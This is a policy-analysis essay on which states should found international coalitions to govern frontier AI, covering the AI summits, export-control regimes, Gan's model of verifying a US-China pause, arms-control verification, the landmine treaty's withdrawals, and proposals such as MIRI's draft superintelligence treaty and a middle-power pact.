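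The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported. France might have persuaded both countries to sign by writing more about security and less about inclusion, but that would probably have disappointed many of the countries for which it had widened the summit.

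In the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), signatories addressed safety mostly by referring to earlier summits. They praised those at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. They did not mention catastrophic harm or the testing of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, had urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

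A year later, India brought the United States and Britain's other partners back together with China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted the declaration, including the United States and China. It came out a day later than observers had expected. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later figure of 91.

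The New Delhi declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Governments at Bletchley had treated safety as protection against disaster, but in New Delhi they presented it largely as a condition for people to adopt the technology. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as one to pool research capabilities. In the preamble, the AI Impact Summit (2026) participants said they believed that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits, which few governments would dispute.

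None of these declarations requires a government to stop or delay the development of a model. The closest promise came from the companies that made the Seoul commitments. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Membership alone does not determine what an agreement says. Bletchley and New Delhi both included the United States and China, but the New Delhi text had weaker wording about danger. This may be partly because it had roughly three times as many signatories. But the earlier Paris text was also weak on severe risks, even though the American government, the one most hostile to regulation, did not sign it. A reluctant state's absence does not strengthen an agreement if the host and the remaining members want to discuss something else.

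### One veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The summits have no fixed membership, so a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it. By contrast, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states. They keep common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, including some advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and each state controls exports under its own laws. The members, which include Russia but not China, change the lists by consensus.

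Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule has held up many updates to its export control lists. Russia faces Western restrictions on technology, so it has a reason to block new ones. Other members have responded by acting in smaller groups. In 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinated restrictions on chipmaking equipment outside the Arrangement. In 2024, several members, including Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Japan, introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology. That September, the United States adopted its own version and eased exports to countries with equivalent rules.

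This case shows more clearly what one member can prevent, because the smaller groups later adopted controls that the full membership had not. But each government writes its own rules on its own timetable, so exporters may find gaps between them. Some countries also base their national control lists on the Wassenaar lists and do not automatically copy what a few members agree among themselves.

The smaller groups could leave Russia out without losing much because it is not an important supplier of advanced chips. Only the states that have the technology to sell need to join export controls, whereas a limit on frontier AI has to include the states that might otherwise build it, such as China. Moving to a smaller group therefore helps most when the state blocking consensus has little to contribute.

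The older change from CoCom to Wassenaar is weak evidence that including a rival weakens the rules. CoCom was a Cold War group in which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, and each member could block another's sensitive exports. The founders of Wassenaar, which replaced it, admitted Russia, and no member can veto another's sales. The end of the Cold War explains both changes. Western governments no longer regarded Moscow as the common enemy, so they were willing to let it in and saw less need for strict controls. They might have loosened the rules even if they had kept Russia out.

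### Why the comparisons do not prove cause

The CoCom problem affects every comparison in this section. Two governments with good relations are more likely to join the same agreement and to accept stronger terms in it. If an agreement has many members and a strong text, good relations could explain both, and the choice of members might have had no separate effect on the wording.

The text can also determine which states join. In A Coruña, governments decided whether to endorse wording that was largely settled, so a demanding draft could have led few of them to sign. Conversely, the easier text of the final American declaration of 2023 may have attracted more states. In either case, membership and content would be related even if no government had chosen the members to influence the content.

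Timing also makes it hard to tell how much the choice of members changed what was agreed. The REAIM organisers built each summit on the last, and the A Coruña text says that the time has come to put the earlier principles into practice. The 2026 text would probably have been more detailed even if all 61 Seoul endorsers had signed again. The technology also advanced, which is the simplest explanation for why superintelligence appears in a military text from 2026 and in none from 2023.

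The hosts also had different aims. Britain wanted its summit to focus on safety, France on action, and India on bringing the benefits of AI to more of the world. Each invited the countries that suited its purpose and drafted a text to match. A researcher who compared only the lists of signatories would attribute to the members choices that the host had made before the summit.

Successive drafts would be better evidence than final texts. If a sentence disappears after one delegation objects and returns when that delegation leaves, the delegation is a likely cause. The two American versions from 2023 come closest to this, but they are nine months apart, and the United States was consulting allies throughout. The Wassenaar case is stronger because members need Russia's agreement to change the lists but not to act separately. But the governments that introduced the new controls already trusted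 one another and wanted to restrict much the same technology, so they did not have to persuade anyone who disagreed.

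## What makes a coalition last?

Membership also affects how long an agreement survives. An agreement can fail because a member leaves or secretly breaks the rules. It can also fail while every member stays and complies, if they cooperate less and less until the agreement has no effect.

A coalition can fail because members leave, cheat or lose interest, and these failures need different remedies. Benefits reserved for members discourage states from leaving but don't reveal cheating. Inspectors can detect cheating, but they cannot stop a government from openly withdrawing. Neither remedy prevents members from losing interest. The model of ten identical states covered only leaving because its members could see each other's effort, which rivals that train AI in closed data centres cannot do.

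### How much checking would two rivals accept?

Verification, the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement, must be strong enough that cheating is not worth the risk and light enough a burden for both rivals to accept. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies both requirements in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan imagines that two countries pause frontier AI for 36 months but continue their safety research. One of them, the follower, starts six months behind.

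Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. Gan derives these payoffs from assumptions about costs, the value of controlling the technology, and the risk of catastrophe, which is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

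With monitoring, inspectors detect a secret programme at random times, at an average rate of m detections a month. Once a country starts to cheat, its rival has w months to find out and restart its own programme. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−mw).

A country that keeps the agreement gets 1.5 more than it would in a race (2.5 − 1.0), while one that cheats undetected gets 2.2 more (3.2 − 1.0). If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets only what it would in a race. The chance that inspectors don't catch it in time is e^(−mw), so cheating is no better on average than keeping the agreement if 2.2 × e^(−mw) is at most 1.5. This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

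Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month (one every 18 months). At this maximum rate, the time available to catch a cheat must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it closes the gap. Inspectors therefore have 12 months at the start of the pause, and a rate of 0.032 findings a month is enough.

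This is weak security, because at that rate inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. The threat deters cheating because a country caught cheating would lose so much, but a government may want better odds when its rival could gain control of a powerful technology. By the same formula, even a 50% chance of catching the breakout in time would take 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either country would pay for.

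### Why growing compute shortens the time

In Gan's example, each country's computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, because companies still buy chips to serve customers. A government could secretly use those chips for research. After 24 months, a follower that cheats has 16 times the computing power it had at the start, while the leader's paused system has not improved. The follower can therefore catch up much faster, although the visible gap between the two countries is the same.

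| Months into the pause | Months available to catch a cheat | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries accept the monitoring as long as it leaves them with a payoff above the 1.0 they would get from racing. At month 18.9, the time available falls below 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave them worse off than racing.

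The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader takes two months to restart after a warning, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation becomes safer and can last until month 25.5. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, includes a five-year US-China pause.

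An agreement between more equal rivals would end sooner. In Gan's main example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. The UN panel estimates that China has about a fifth of the American computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. In Gan's nearest case to that ratio, the follower's research is equivalent to about 18% of the leader's computing power, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. The comparison is rough because countries do not spend all that computing power on frontier research, but it suggests that the main example overstates how long an agreement would last.

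Gan's assumptions make the problem look easier than it is. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both governments believe every finding. Monitoring is also assumed to cost only money, so a country loses nothing when foreign inspectors learn how its systems work. Even under these assumptions, Gan shows that both countries may race when an agreement would be worthwhile, so a workable deal may never happen.

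The model also makes the problem look harder by assuming that the follower has won once it overtakes the paused leader. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

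The threat to restart the race may also fail if a race is too dangerous. In Gan's simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join in. Restarting becomes the better choice only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. So if governments become much more afraid of a race, they have a stronger reason to sign an agreement but a less credible way to punish anyone who breaks it.

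Gan calls the numbers illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast, but the time to respond shrinks in every version of the model that starts with any. Within the model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would stop this shrinkage, but inspectors would then have to check chip purchases as well as research. Otherwise, the parties could agree in advance to tighten inspections each year or to restart on a fixed date.

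### What inspectors caught, and what they missed

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared several weapons agreements and concluded that strong verification is essential.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. States report on their own laboratories, and a support unit of three people handles the paperwork. The Soviet Union joined and kept a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned the programme's size only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

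The Biological Weapons Convention may lack inspections partly because biological work is hard to inspect. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed system of checks because, its ambassador said, a country that cheated could still hide significant work at undeclared sites. The Americans also worried that the checks could expose companies' confidential information. Supporters of an AI agreement would face both objections.

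An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations, which led to UN sanctions and eventually to the nuclear deal of 2015. So inspectors were most useful in confirming someone else's accusation. An AI agreement might likewise depend on employees who report a secret project, and on inspectors with the right to follow up.

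Even when inspectors find a violation, the violator may escape binding sanctions, as Syria did. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can order an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. The organisation suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council, the only body that could impose binding sanctions. In Gan's model, the injured country responds by itself. An AI coalition that relied on the Security Council would give five states, including the United States and China, a veto over the punishment.

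The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had the most thorough checks, including short-notice inspections, satellites and a joint commission to settle disputes. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the latest of them, New START, in August 2022, and suspended its participation the following February, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each had lost its best means of checking that the other did. A conflict outside the treaty had weakened it without either side admitting to a breach of the limits, and a dispute over Taiwan or trade could weaken a US-China agreement on AI in the same way.

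These are a handful of prominent cases, and governments may have chosen strong inspections where cheating was easiest to detect. It therefore matters whether AI is more like missiles or more like biology. AI resembles missiles in some ways, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites an argument that inspectors can detect and count computing power. But as algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer chips to train an equally dangerous model. Some of the researchers the paper reviews would revise a treaty's computing limit every year, and others every couple of months. If a coalition could not agree on revisions, its limit would cover a shrinking share of dangerous models.

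### The landmine treaty

A coalition can also go ahead without the states that matter most, as the founders of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty did when they banned anti-personnel landmines. Twenty-nine years later, there is enough evidence to see how that turned out.

In the mid-1990s, governments were discussing landmines in UN talks where every state had to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would accept only modest limits. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states at a conference in Ottawa and invited them to return 14 months later to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Countries that objected could stay away, but they could not block the text.

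A core group of states promoted the plan to ban anti-personnel mines. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's own history lists Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the draft treaty. According to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, the group met informally while the UN General Assembly urged states to negotiate a ban, in a resolution that no state voted against. In June 1997, 154 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration of support.

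The United States joined the negotiations only at the last drafting session, in Oslo that September. It proposed five amendments and said it would sign only if the others accepted all of them. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning Washington think tank, believes the amendments would have weakened the treaty. The other governments rejected the package. The United States wanted to keep mines available to defend South Korea, and it never joined the treaty. Russia and China didn't join either.

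In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. The newsletter Global Rift, citing the campaigners' annual report, Landmine Monitor, says 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

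The treaty also seems to have influenced some non-parties. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States stopped producing mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and spent more than any other country on clearing them. But this restraint depended on who was president. In 2022 the Biden administration limited where mines could be used, but in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on 2 December 2025, the same week the treaty's members met in Geneva.

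### Why five members left

Five members gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The last withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, after a six-month notice period. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. About 162 members remain, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026.

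All five gave Russia as the reason. The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* quotes Lithuania's foreign minister calling Putin's Russia "the greatest long-term existential threat to Europe". Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, and the five did not want to give up a weapon that a likely attacker was using. Doubts about American protection may have contributed. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies.

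The exit rule may have encouraged them to act early. A member cannot complete its withdrawal while fighting a war, so a country that fears invasion has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine remains a party but has used mines anyway.

The five had also joined late. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005 (Delval and Rogers, 2025, *Legality and Reality*). Finland ratified it in 2012, followed by Poland. None of the five belonged to the core group. Norway was a member of that group and has stayed in the treaty, although it also borders Russia. Governments may value a treaty more when they helped to write it. But Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, so Norway may just have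 less use for mines.

The five states lost very little by leaving the treaty. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that many of Finland's defence partners cannot sell it the million mines it wants, at a planned cost of about €100 million, because the treaty still binds them. But about six Finnish companies could make them, and the Finnish army sees possible customers in Poland and the Baltic states. Neighbours that leave together can therefore supply one another. Poland's plans are much larger, at 14.7 million mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the number that all the members have destroyed together.

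### Can a coalition last without the strongest states?

The landmine treaty lasted more than 26 years before any member left, so it could endure without the strongest states. If the core group had waited for the United States or Russia, it would probably have ended up with a weaker treaty or none. But the coalition could not constrain Russia, and members left where the Russian threat was greatest. Most of the remaining members don't face a neighbour that might invade and use mines, so they give up little by keeping the promise.

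An AI coalition without the United States or China could divide in a similar way. A country with no frontier developers could promise never to train a dangerous model and keep that promise for decades, because it would give up almost nothing. A member with ambitious AI companies, like Finland, would face a powerful non-party that was still free to use what the member had renounced.

The pressure would probably build faster than it did with mines. A country gives up little by banning mines until it expects a war, whereas a limit on AI would put it at a disadvantage every month that outsiders kept advancing. The founders might still influence non-parties by making some practices disreputable, as the landmine campaigners did. A company would find it harder to sell a system that most governments had condemned. But the American record on mines suggests that a powerful non-party can abandon its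 restraint with a single memo.

### Testing the AI groupings

The weapons agreements suggest five things to look for in an AI coalition: a ratified text, a secretariat with its own budget, survival of a change of government, benefits that stop when a member leaves, and verification that rivals trust. The table applies them to four groupings as of early December 2026.

| Condition | Institutes' network | WAICO | Pax Silica | US-China dialogue |
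|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified text | No | Ratifications under way | No | No |
| Secretariat and budget | None at its founding; Britain coordinates | Secretariat in Shanghai; annual contributions | None announced | None |
| Change of government | Survived the US change of 2025 under a new name | Untested | No change in Washington yet | The 2024 channel lapsed in 2025 |
| Benefits that stop on leaving | A part in joint tests | A vote; few others so far | Few; no guaranteed access to chips | Incident warnings, once the channel works |
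| Verification | None | None known | None | None |

Most AI groupings are less than four years old, so their survival so far is weak evidence that they will last. The landmine treaty had also lost no members after four years in force, and at least four of the five countries that later left had not yet joined. The United States has also changed presidents only once since the first AI summit. Pax Silica and the current talks with China both began under Trump, so neither will be tested by a change of president until January 2029, if they last that long.

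Ratification seems to slow an exit but not prevent it. The five countries that left the landmine treaty had to win votes in parliament and wait six months, which gave other members time to object and prepare. By contrast, the Iran nuclear deal was a political agreement that Congress had never ratified, and the United States left it after a change of president. Iran kept to its limits at first, then began to exceed them as American sanctions returned. For frontier AI, a six-month notice period might not be enough unless inspectors could keep working throughout it, because a country could use the time to prepare to move quickly past the agreement's limits.

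Governments may also take too long to ratify a detailed AI treaty. They could instead start with a framework convention, like the UN climate convention, in which states first accept general duties and later add specific ones in separate protocols. Legal scholars cited by Scholefield and colleagues propose listing the AI protocols at the outset, with a timetable, so that members could not postpone the difficult ones indefinitely. This would give some protection against an agreement that lasts but achieves nothing.

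A secretariat can keep work going when ministers lose interest, but it does not guarantee that the work is useful. WAICO has the most formal structure of the four groupings but has not published a safety standard. The institutes' network has less structure and has produced guidance on testing, though it dropped "safety" from its name. Judging whether a coalition has lasted therefore means looking at what its members still do as well as whether they still meet.

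Benefits can help hold a coalition together if members would lose them by leaving. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear technology, and the chemical weapons organisation trains specialists and supports peaceful chemistry. AI groupings offer similar help, but little of it depends on staying a member. The institutes publish much of their guidance, for instance, so a country that left could still read it. Publishing it is good for safety elsewhere but gives members less reason to stay.

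None of the four groupings has a way to check its members' conduct, and most have made few commitments that could be checked. If one did agree on limits, counting chips would be easier than judging models. The British institute's view is that today's tests cannot certify a system as safe (quoted in Scholefield et al.). An institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so others would have to take its results on trust. Members of the institutes' network might accept one another's results. The United States and China trust each other much less and would need inspectors whom both accept, but neither government has publicly agreed to admit any.

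## Which states should a safety coalition start with?

People who want firmer limits on frontier AI than today's groupings offer have proposed new coalitions, but they disagree about which states should found them. Some would start with the United States and China, some with the United States and its allies, and some with the middle powers. The UN has started with all countries, and only its version exists, so the case for the others depends on guesses about how governments would behave.

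### The two leaders

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) by halting progress towards it, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is narrower than the US government's term "super intelligence". It argues that ASI could cause human extinction if companies build it before researchers know how to control it.

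Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with a lot of power or particular leverage over AI could join the Council later. They want to keep the Council small so that fewer governments have to agree before it can change the rules. Ordinary membership would be open to as many countries as possible, so the few states on the Council would set the rules for most of the others.

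The draft limits how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training a similar model would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach the upper limit.

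The draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation models with 10²² operations, too few to trigger an inspection.

The coalition would grow through rewards and penalties. Members could use its computing clusters for permitted work, and rich members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and could face sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on selling AI services to members. If a country raced to build ASI anyway, members could escalate to cyberattacks on the project and, as a last step, seize or destroy its hardware.

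### Could two leaders contain everyone else?

Scher and colleagues, who belong to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, write that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The team also argues that the agreement could work without every country as a member. Both claims can be true if the coalition can restrain outsiders without their consent, which the team thinks it could do by controlling chips.

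The argument depends on how few companies supply advanced chips and the parts and equipment needed to make them. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the team points to SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could stop selling these products to outsiders and block their remote access to the coalition's data centres. The outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, so the danger from them should shrink over time.

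The team thinks outsiders could do harm. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and might secretly move their own research there. Scientists could emigrate, and companies in member states would complain about foreign competitors that had no safety costs. The draft therefore forbids citizens of member states from assisting banned research anywhere. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. If it kept letting inspectors in, this would stop it from using the notice period to prepare for a race.

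The team hopes that adherence to an ASI ban would be at least as good as adherence to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but by the team's own reasoning, a ban that only matched the NPT would have failed. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and built them despite heavy sanctions. The NPT is still useful with four exceptions, but the team writes that one incautious ASI project could nullify everyone else's restraint.

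The reply must be that advanced chips are harder to make in secret than a bomb, which is plausible today because so few companies can make them. It becomes less convincing as algorithms improve and a project needs fewer chips. The team accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, but expects this to take a country with few chips many years. The threefold annual improvement came from a worldwide industry with plenty of hardware for experiments, so an isolated country would probably progress more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

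The plan also needs the US and Chinese governments to want it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in 2025, and Trump has since spoken out against international regulation of the technology. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and the planned US-China incident channel could be a modest first step. But the two governments have struggled to set up that channel, and they are still far from inspecting each other's data centres.

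Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people in a private company would control the most powerful technology in history. But for a country outside the Council, the agreement would instead put Washington and Beijing in control of that technology. The coalition's technical body could tighten the training limits immediately, for 30 days, unless the Council objected.

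### The United States and its allies

A group of allies could begin without China and make safety a condition of trading with them. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether their rules for AI met a common standard. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation works similarly. An international body audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from countries that do it badly.

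Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts the United States and its allies in charge. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI, and stopping non-members from undermining those two efforts.

Both proposals are clubs in Nordhaus's sense, but restricting chip sales has an advantage over his tariffs. A tariff on a polluting country reduces pollution only if that country gives in, whereas a country that cannot buy advanced chips will find it harder to train a dangerous model even if it never accepts the club's standards.

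Allies are also the easiest founders to bring together. They already trust one another more than they trust China, and they make most of the equipment a chip embargo would depend on. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, citing CNBC, reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks at the G7 summit in June 2026. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

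However, an embargo gives outsiders a reason to make their own chips. MIRI's team reports that China is trying to copy every step of chip production, though slowly. If China were in the coalition, inspectors would monitor any chips it learned to make. But in a coalition of American allies, those chips would be the biggest gap in the embargo, and China could sell them to other countries that had failed or refused certification. The coalition could then lose its main means of pressure just as Chinese models caught up.

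American allies have begun to see the same danger in their own position. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) uses the episode to argue that Europe, Japan and South Korea need alternatives. Its suggestions include stockpiling chips, supporting Asian manufacturers such as Rapidus and Samsung, and keeping open-weight models as a fallback.

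A defender of the club can answer that these projects will take years, and Brookings accepts that its measures would not close the gap in frontier computing. The delay could be valuable if members used it to make their own systems safer rather than to extend their lead. Outsiders could also get chips by meeting the certification standard and joining the club. China would have to believe it could pass, but Davis's research on how founders use vague entry rules to favour their friends suggests it would doubt this.

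No government has tried this kind of club. The American chip rule of November 2026 rewards countries for keeping computing power from Chinese customers, regardless of what their own AI companies do about safety.

### The middle powers

Both plans above need US support from the start, but a proposed middle-power agreement assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. It would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. By rough arithmetic, the European Union and India would together meet both thresholds, although both have joined Pax Silica. The thresholds protect early signatories, who would not have to confront a superpower until the group had some economic weight.

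Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which research was too dangerous and how to punish it. Penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would apply them together so that a superpower could not single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, the agreement would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat that justified self-defence.

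The argument for this plan is that middle powers have less to lose from a halt than the two superpowers do. A middle power cannot win a race to ASI. If a superpower loses control of its system, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, other countries have to hope that it respects their independence. As more countries joined, staying outside would become a greater disadvantage, and each superpower might eventually see joining as a way to isolate the other.

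Experts and policymakers discussed a less drastic idea at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. BetaKit attended on condition that it name only Yoshua Bengio. Participants wanted middle powers, perhaps under Canadian leadership, to create an authority over AI companies that would be independent of both superpowers. One adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to make such a demand, and took this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant said that some employees of American AI companies wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust their own government, but this account is anonymous and second-hand. Carney's reported comments at the G7 that week suggest that Canada might prefer to follow the United States.

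The United States has far more resources for AI than the EU, South Korea or Japan. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in American AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The EU has up to €10 billion of public money for its programme of large AI data centres and hopes to attract at least another €20 billion from investors. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Even Japan's new effort to build models for robots will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the US government could restrict.

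Middle powers could help stop ASI without matching American spending, because a coalition with that goal mainly has to withhold supplies rather than build frontier AI. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and memory that American companies need, and they could stop selling them.

Using this leverage would be expensive and risky. Washington could respond by restricting chips, tightening cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on semiconductors or casting doubt on its security guarantees. Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their exports as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It also notes that the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover a middle-power group that has nothing to do with China. It would be hard to make a credible threat of self-defence against a nuclear-armed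 state, and a credible one would be dangerous.

Economic pressure would also have to start before a superpower thought it was close to ASI, because by then it might accept complete isolation for a chance at permanent dominance. But middle powers would be less alarmed at that earlier stage and less willing to bear the economic cost.

### Everyone

The UN tried the broadest approach. In August 2025, its General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus. The resolution created an expert panel and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue, both limited to civilian AI.

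The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General held an open call, and three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reports. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General then proposed to the General Assembly one list balanced by region, gender and level of technological development.

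No more than two of the UN AI panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can have at most four seats between them, even though they dominate frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* warns that the rule could exclude world-class experts. But without it, other countries could easily dismiss the panel as representing only the United States and China.

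In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

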